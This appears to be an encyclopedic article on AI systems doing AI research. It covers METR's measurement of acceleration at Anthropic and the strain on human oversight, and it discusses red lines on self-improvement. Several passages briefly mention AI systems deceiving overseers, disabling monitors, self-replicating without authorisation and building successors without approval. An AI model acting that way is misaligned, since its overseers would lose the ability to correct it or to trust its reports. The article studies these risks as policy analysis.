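# Limits and oversight for AI systems that do AI research, and the use of automated research for safety

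## How AI systems do AI research, and why this strains oversight

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that produces new AI models, from choosing ideas to training and testing. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Since 2025, the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have given a growing share of this work to AI systems, so each generation of models now helps build the next. This practice is usually called automated AI research.

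The idea of AI systems doing AI research is decades old. In 1964, I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Much of the concern about such plans is about oversight, which here means that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. When machines do more of the research, and do it faster, people have more to check and less time to check it.

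### From an idea to a released model

A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is a very large neural network. Its behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the network gives good outputs, not from code that programmers write line by line. Most AI R&D is a search for better training procedures and better data.

Researchers start by suggesting changes, such as a new source of training data or a different way of scoring answers, and someone decides which suggestions deserve staff and computing time. Engineers write the code and try each change on small models first, because a full-size run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea. They then judge whether the gain will hold at large scale. Changes that survive go into the main training run, which occupies a great many computers for weeks or months. During this run, the network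 first learns to predict text and then, in post-training, gets feedback on its answers and on tasks it attempts in simulated environments. Testers then look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and the company fixes what it can before releasing the model. In practice, the order is less strict, because companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it to the public.

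Toner and colleagues sort AI research tasks by the two main research jobs at most frontier companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and divide up the computing budget. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, and build datasets and simulated environments. AI agents (programs in which a language model plans steps, runs code and acts on the results) have made the most progress on engineering tasks.

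*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers can now give Claude a goal without specifying the method. For example, when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time and traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two to three days of work.

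Agents also run experiments, at least when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. The figures therefore don't carry over to real training runs, but they are useful for comparing models with each other and with a skilled person.

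The role of AI systems is less visible in the main training run and the safety tests, but it may matter more for oversight. Language models now filter training data, grade solutions and judge answers during safety training, on a scale that human graders could not match. Through this kind of work, one model shapes what its successor learns. One company employee told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated environments for training future models.

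Humans still mostly choose what to work on. To test how well models make such choices, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the human had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In a November 2026 statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted an outside finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

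Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies writing about themselves, and Toner and colleagues point out that a company may choose what it shares to attract investment. They also report that private conversations confirmed the heavy use of AI tools. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general trend.

### Automation, uplift and acceleration

People often slide from "AI writes most of the code" to "AI progress is about to explode". Several separate claims lie in between.

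Automation is the share of research that AI systems do, with or without supervision. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of a researcher or a team. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. A high value for one of these measures does not guarantee a high value for the next.

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Ten hours of work then take five and a half, so the team moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would only double its pace. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code.

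Uplift also does not translate fully into acceleration. A team with twice the output does not make twice the progress if its experiments wait for computers or the easy ideas have run out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a wide gap of this kind in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

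AI R&D could speed up substantially while people are still doing part of it. METR (2026) criticised the argument in an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility, among other things.

### The feedback loop

AI research differs from other fields that use AI because its product is also one of its tools. When a model does research tasks, the company gets through more ideas and experiments in a month, so the next model arrives sooner, is better, or costs less to run. The company immediately uses that model for research, and the cycle repeats with greater research capacity. Better chips would feed a similar loop, but a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can redeploy software almost immediately.

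The workforce could become very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate could be off by perhaps ten times in either direction, and it assumes models that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

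This loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. It can also run for a long time without causing one, because each round may yield less improvement than the last.

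Economists have a simple model of that contest between growing labour and harder ideas. Let $A$ stand for the quality of AI software and $E$ for the amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour adds and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation the software is the labour, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, every improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually state the condition as $r > 1$, with $r = \lambda/\beta$.

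Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after roughly a year and a half progress would be ten times its original speed.

This calculation is a weak basis for a forecast. It assumes full automation from the first day and no shortage of computing power or data. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for $r$ extends below 1, where progress would fade. The underlying data also come from years in which computing power grew fast, so some of the apparent return to research may be due to the added computing power. However, most estimates leave out gains from post-training, and including them would raise $r$. Training time is another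 obstacle, because a main training run can take three months or more, however quickly agents write the code for it. Companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after training, though nobody knows how far this can go.

### Two views of where the loop leads

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop with people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. According to its report, *When AI Builds AI*, participants with strong opinions tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and then to systems far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still short of human performance in some key areas. Some observers outside the workshop also regard AI in research as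 an ordinary extension of software tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

The disagreement is largely about what the remaining human tasks are like. On the fast view, they are harder versions of tasks that AI already does, and automating some of them speeds up work on the rest, so a bottleneck only delays progress. On the slow view, the tasks automated so far were the ones that are easy to describe and grade, and success with them is weak evidence that AI can do messy work such as setting a research programme. Progress is then fast only until it reaches the next task that AI can't do.

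Toner and colleagues describe variants of both. In what they call the "fizzle", AI might automate nearly everything, but progress still stalls because each round of research adds too little capability to sustain the next. Or researchers might keep finding that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research could then move very fast with people still central to it, which neither camp's slogan describes well.

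It is also unclear how much automated AI research would change outside the AI companies. An AI system that excels at AI research may need little data to learn medicine or manufacturing, or it may need large amounts of data and slow trial and error in every new field. If it needs the latter, large effects elsewhere would come some time after laboratories became highly automated, and governments could use that time.

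New evidence only partly settles this dispute. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a limit on general intelligence and the other saw poor software tooling that would soon improve. Finding no bottleneck is just as ambiguous, because there may be one that research has not yet reached. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but METR had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the work and was not confident in the result. This finding counts against a plateau in the very near term but leaves the longer-term dispute open. Sceptics have not changed their minds either. Scientific American in 2026 quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who spoke of a "hype train".

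Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that preparation should start now. Much of the case for preparing does not depend on an explosion.

### Why speed alone strains oversight

Suppose a developer puts a new model into use every 24 weeks and needs eight weeks to review each one. (The numbers are invented; what matters is how they relate.) After the review, 16 weeks remain to repair the faults it found and test the repairs before the next model takes over. If models instead arrive every 12 weeks and the review still takes eight, only four weeks remain, so doubling the pace cuts the time for repairs to a quarter. At three times the original pace, the review ends on the day the next model arrives. At any faster pace, the next model takes over before the review is finished.

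In this example, a fault that nobody repairs in time can pass into the next model even if the models aren't hostile and the reviewers are careful, because the faulty model is already writing code, grading answers and generating training tasks for its successor. A review required only before public release comes too late to prevent this, since by then the model has been doing research inside the company for some time.

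Real conditions differ from the example in ways that can make oversight easier or harder. The amount of material to review also grows. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure overstates the gain in productivity, but not the amount of text that someone has to read. Developers may also take larger steps instead of more frequent ones, which leaves the review schedule unchanged but gives reviewers more to find each time. And people who stop doing the research gradually lose the skill to judge it, a danger that Chan and colleagues stress.

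Reviews could become faster, however. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change, and estimates from past records that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service and missed the rest. This approach relies on one AI system to check another, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. Competition also discourages thorough review, since a company that waits for its reviewers may lose ground to one that does not.

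Developers can respond in three broad ways. They can limit the authority of AI systems by deciding in advance which research decisions a system may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. They can try to make oversight keep pace with the research by improving review tools, bringing in outside evaluators and slowing the research when review falls behind. Or they can direct automated labour to safety, so that the agents that speed up model development also work on making those models do what their developers and users intend. The third approach is attractive because the supply of labour would grow along with the problem, but people would then have to judge safety research they did not do themselves.

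## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A safeguard that tightens as research speeds up requires a measure of that speed, but no instrument measures it directly. An assessor can track how fast the models improve, ask researchers how much faster they work, count the code they produce, or estimate the share of research that AI does. At Anthropic in 2026, these methods produced figures from about 2 to 12. Most of the spread arises because the methods measure different things, but each method also has its own errors.

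### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is the assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and got most of the data they asked for. According to METR's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, headcount, computing power, spending on AI agents, counts of code and staff surveys. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so its conclusions rest on records and interviews.

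Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. That range is a judgement based on everything the team saw, including non-public evidence. The more precise figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from a statistical analysis of benchmark scores alone.

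The result was higher than some specialists had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with graded answers. Any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so it can't track progress for long. Epoch AI, a research group, gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. An S-shaped curve links a model's position on the scale to its expected score on each benchmark. In a simple form,

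$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $a$ the steepness of its curve. A benchmark with a steep curve separates models only over a narrow band of ability. One with a shallow curve is useful for longer. Because the bands overlap, the scale can connect an old model to a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

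Anthropic keeps its own version of this index, the AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. If the scores had risen 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it (invented numbers), the acceleration would be 1.9, meaning Anthropic would be making about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

METR's estimate depends on which models it included and how it dated them. It dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, Brinsa reports, because a company may hold a model back for months or never release it. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and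 that METR got a higher figure because it added these newer models. The newer models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-time jump. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

### Errors in the index

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. It also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

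The reason is that the scale has no natural unit, so nobody can observe whether a gain from 150 to 160 is as large as one from 140 to 150. Analysts have to assume how far apart tasks are in difficulty, and placing the hardest tasks further apart makes recent progress look faster. More data on the same benchmarks would not necessarily solve this.

The choice of comparison period can also distort the estimate. Anthropic may have improved its models unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look more impressive. According to Bot Mutiny, when METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR said the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The first explanation would weaken the finding of a doubling, while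 the second would leave it largely intact.

An earlier starting date could raise the estimate. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score across the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that acceleration. Compared with 2022 or 2023, progress today might look considerably more than twice as fast.

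Useful tests are also becoming scarcer. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, notes that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's index score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The other models' values on the new chart also shifted slightly. With fewer tests, a lucky result on one affects the total score more.

Even a perfect index of this type would cover only clearly specified tasks with checkable answers. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to choose a research direction or interpret an odd result. Infobae reports that METR gave this as one reason the figure could be too high. METR also thought the figure could be too low, if further automation of research is already adding to the pace.

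### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress at an AI company can speed up for reasons other than AI. The company may have hired more people, found better data or bought more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's compute was already growing in the earlier period, so it could explain a change of pace only if its growth had sped up.

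METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. By that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the index's rise from 1 to 1.9, and other causes for about 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and it isn't based on a controlled comparison, since nobody can observe the same company in the same year without its AI tools.

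The people closest to the research also disagreed about the causes. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

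Epoch AI observes that the acceleration of April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning (training by reward). AI systems wrote very little of Anthropic's code at that time, so a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI systems doing the research. The benchmark trend alone does not show whether an acceleration came from a new method or a feedback loop, so the 80% figure depends heavily on METR's other evidence.

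Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, although its public wording obscured this. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

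The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards when the pace doubles. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No current method can distinguish a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2.0. A rule with a sharp limit therefore also has to state who acts, and how, when an estimate is close to the limit and its margin of error is large.

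### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of the possible bottlenecks and forecasts.

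The public version includes the index result and its interval, so outsiders can debate the benchmark trend. They are much less able to judge the 80% estimate or the claim that no major bottleneck is in sight, the two findings that matter most for whether the pace will keep rising. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it, so even full access might not have settled whether those findings were right.

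McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement carried by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument if the removed pages explain how to speed up research, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Anthropic, which made the decision to redact, was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

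Other facts about the process also affect how much to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

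### Why staff surveys run high

Employees reported the 12-fold productivity gain in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they voted with emoji reactions. According to The Indian Express, staff using Mythos 5 had given about half that figure a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the whole company.

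Even honest answers might be misleading. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Suppose a researcher who once ran one experiment a week now runs twelve. Counting experiments would overstate her gain in productivity if the extra ones are less valuable. They probably are, on average, because she would probably have chosen the most promising experiment first.

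People also notice speed more easily than value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median speed-up of 3x from AI tools, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, but still had tentative doubts about the size of both. When asked the same question about different dates, participants put the value multiplier at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. Estimates for several dates could be more useful than a single answer if the bias stays constant, but the March 2025 figure relies on participants' memory of a year earlier.

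Survey design can add further errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. These faults can bias a survey in either direction, so a policy cannot correct for them by dividing every self-report by a fixed number.

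### What eight times as much code implies

Counting merged code avoids relying on people's own sense of how productive they are. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge per day that coding agents alone had produced a researcher uplift of more than 2 times. He presented this as his own opinion, which others at METR disagree with, and said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

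A standard model from economics shows how such an inference works. Let research output $R$ depend on code $C$ and on all other work $N$, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results:

$$R = C^{s}N^{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the share of their time that researchers spend on coding. In this model, they keep the same split of time when coding gets faster, so $N$ does not change. If useful code rises by a factor of $k$, research output rises by a factor of $k^{s}$. If researchers spend half their time on coding and produce eight times as much useful code, uplift is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

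Kwa's inference assumes that today's code is as good as code from before 2025 and no wordier. If half of the new code is padding or needs later repair, the amount of useful code has increased fourfold instead of eightfold. The table gives the uplift in this model for several combinations.

| Share of time spent on coding | 8 times the useful code | 4 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
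| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The uplift is therefore above 2 only if coding plays a large role and the code is nearly as useful as before. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, which makes the lower values more plausible.

The main objection is that coding may not be the bottleneck. In the model, researchers can make up for scarce ideas by writing more code, but in practice they may be unable to. At the opposite extreme, where every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work, Amdahl's law limits a team that spent half its time on coding to at most doubling its output. A commenter on Kwa's post worked out that the team could also at most double its useful code. An eightfold increase in code would then be hard to explain unless much of the extra code does nothing for research.

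Another commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Such a team does produce more code, and the code may be well written, but most of the extra code goes into ideas the team then drops. The code count therefore casts doubt on a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much valuable research Anthropic gained.

### Measuring the share of research that AI does

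Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Leads" corresponds to the level Anthropic labels AL4, at which Claude leads the work under human supervision. The index measures automation, and work can count as led by Claude even if people supervise it closely.

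Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a model tends to overrate Claude's part in a project, the index will be too high, and switching to a different rating model could change the trend even if the work stays the same. Having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings would reveal much of this error. The boundary between levels is also a weakness. When engineers stop rewriting Claude's plans and only approve them, a large share of the work may cross the boundary at once, with little change in speed.

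The index does not directly measure acceleration, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people used to do the 26% of the work that Claude now leads, and that this part now takes no time. If the other 74% has not sped up, research moves at $1/0.74$, or about 1.35 times the old pace. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the remaining work. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and only slightly through fully autonomous contributions.

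Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly bring it near full automation by the end of that year. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes this conceivable. But Claude presumably took over the easiest work first, so a curve fitted to that work is little help in predicting how quickly it will take over the rest.

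In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a share, stating that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). A system that needs help that often can be valuable, but we can't tell from the milestone how much time OpenAI saves after accounting for the time its staff spend helping and checking results. A policy that scales with acceleration cannot use the milestone without that information.

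### Other indicators a developer could track

Each of these measures fails in a different way, so an assessor learns more from several that should change together. A developer could record how its researchers divide their time between writing code, planning and reviewing AI output, and how much of its research budget goes to computing and AI agents compared with salaries. If AI is replacing human research labour, both records should change, although an expensive training run or rapid hiring would also shift the budget.

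To be useful for safety, the same records should separate capabilities work from safety work instead of giving only an average pace, since AI might speed up capabilities work far more. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have addressed part of this question. Developers can also count how often an AI system subverts its own research, for example by disabling a monitor, and measure how much of its output people still understand. Counts of subversion are comparable only if detection effort is consistent, since otherwise a company that searches harder will look worse than one that doesn't search.

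Companies could give commercially sensitive figures to auditors or selected officials and publish the rest. Outsiders can also look for AI's effects in public data. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, in an August 2026 piece listed by METR, examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the discovery rate. Researchers can do this without a company's permission, but they will miss any discoveries it keeps secret.

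### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

If AI doubles the pace of AI research, that pace could then stay doubled, fade or keep rising, and only the last would be a self-sustaining acceleration. A paper by Cunningham and colleagues models how AI may speed up AI R&D and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Parker Whitfill and Cunningham introduced the work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note from METR.

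The growth model from the previous section, in which research labour $E$ improves software quality $A$, shows what one would have to measure. In its symbols, the growth rate of $A$ is $g = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\dot g}{g} = \lambda\frac{\dot E}{E} - \beta g$$

Progress speeds up only while the first term on the right is larger than the second. With Chan and colleagues' averages for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, research labour must grow by more than about 0.72% for every 1% improvement in the software. Full automation would meet this condition. While people still do part of the work, whether progress speeds up depends on how much research labour each better model adds.

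In this model, a one-time rise in uplift increases $g$ only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find and the pace falls again without further growth in labour. An assessor would therefore need repeated measurements of uplift and of progress. METR's main result compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it cannot show whether the pace rose further within the second period. The successive estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 don't show this either, because METR obtained the higher figure by adding newer models to the data.

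METR still saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it had found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her argument depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds. The figure from staff polls doubled from about 6 to about 12 within months, which would suggest that effective research labour is growing very fast, but the polls are the least reliable of the measurements.

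## Setting limits on what an AI system may decide in research

Developers can limit what an AI system may decide without knowing exactly how fast research is moving. A rule that a person must approve every large training run works the same way whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Such a rule has its own problems, because someone must specify which decisions it covers, and the person who approves them needs a real chance to say no.

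### Ability, behaviour and authority

A limit on ability rules out any system that could do a certain thing, such as design a new nerve agent. A limit on behaviour allows the ability but forbids its use, so a system may know how to break into computers but must never do it. A limit on authority requires a person to approve certain decisions, such as starting a training run, even though the system may be able to start the run itself and the run may be harmless. Banks often treat large transfers this way. A clerk knows how to send the money, but a colleague must approve the transfer in the payment software before it goes through.

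Developers use different methods to limit a model's abilities, behaviour and authority. They test its abilities before deploying it, but the tests can miss some. They use monitoring software to detect forbidden behaviour, though the software may detect it only afterwards. To limit authority, they withhold the passwords and permissions that an action requires, so the limit depends on their computer security and on the people who hold the permissions.

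A developer that refused to build AI systems with the skills to build their successors would give up most of the benefit of automating AI research, because a useful research assistant needs much the same skills. Both jobs involve writing training code, running experiments and working out why a run failed. By limiting the systems' authority instead, the developer can keep most of their labour and reserve a few decisions for people.

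Proposals often mix the categories. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes "behavioural red lines" as boundaries that AI systems must not cross, and one of its examples is unauthorised self-replication. The rule is worded as a limit on behaviour, but whether an act breaks it depends on who approved the act. If an engineer tells a system to copy itself to a second server, the copying is authorised and does not break the rule.

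### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

The best-known limit on self-improvement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no system may "be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

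The signatories said the limit covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". A system would therefore break the limit by training a stronger successor on its own, even one with a different design, but not by training a small spam filter.

The words "be able to" make this a limit on ability, but the condition about approval lets developers comply in two ways. They can build systems that lack the skill, or they can build skilled systems and block them from acting without a person's approval, which amounts to a limit on authority.

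Read strictly, the statement's requirement of human "assistance" rules out fully automated development of a successor, even if a person approves every step. Approving work that AI systems do entirely by themselves does not count as assisting with it. The signatories did not define how much assistance is enough.

Another of the five red lines is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. Human approval depends on this condition, because a person's approval of a proposal is not a useful check if the system has misled them about it.

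The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and working tests of the red lines to be in place before systems came close to crossing them. They also wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to global markets depend on domestic rules that meet a common standard. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials responded with enthusiasm. Their response is some evidence of interest, but not a commitment.

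The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025 at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state and ministers. They asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Their concerns went well beyond AI research and included engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. They also warned that developers were giving AI systems more freedom to act and decide even though some systems had already behaved deceptively.

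The campaign lists self-improvement as an example of a possible red line, but the Call leaves governments to negotiate the actual limits. This makes the Call broader and less exact than the Beijing statement. Russell and Bengio backed both. For automated research, the Call added political support to the earlier idea.

The proposed limit on self-improvement without human approval was imprecise. AI systems already write training code, filter data and grade answers for their successors, which is all self-improvement in a broad sense. Under that reading, developers break the limit every day unless a person approves each piece of work. Under a narrow reading, only a system that builds its successor unaided breaks it, and a company could automate almost everything else first. A developer can avoid much of this ambiguity by listing specific decisions that its computers can record, such as starting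 a run above a certain size or changing the file that defines a reward.

### Four safeguards and an undefined term

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what the Beijing red line would require in practice. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop where 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government broadly agreed on four safeguards and on two thresholds by which developers should have the safeguards in place.

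A company reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, the layoffs would halve it. Giving up the agents would cut output by more than half if they had more than doubled it, so the threshold corresponds to an uplift of about 2. Kwa's disputed estimate would put Anthropic above this threshold.

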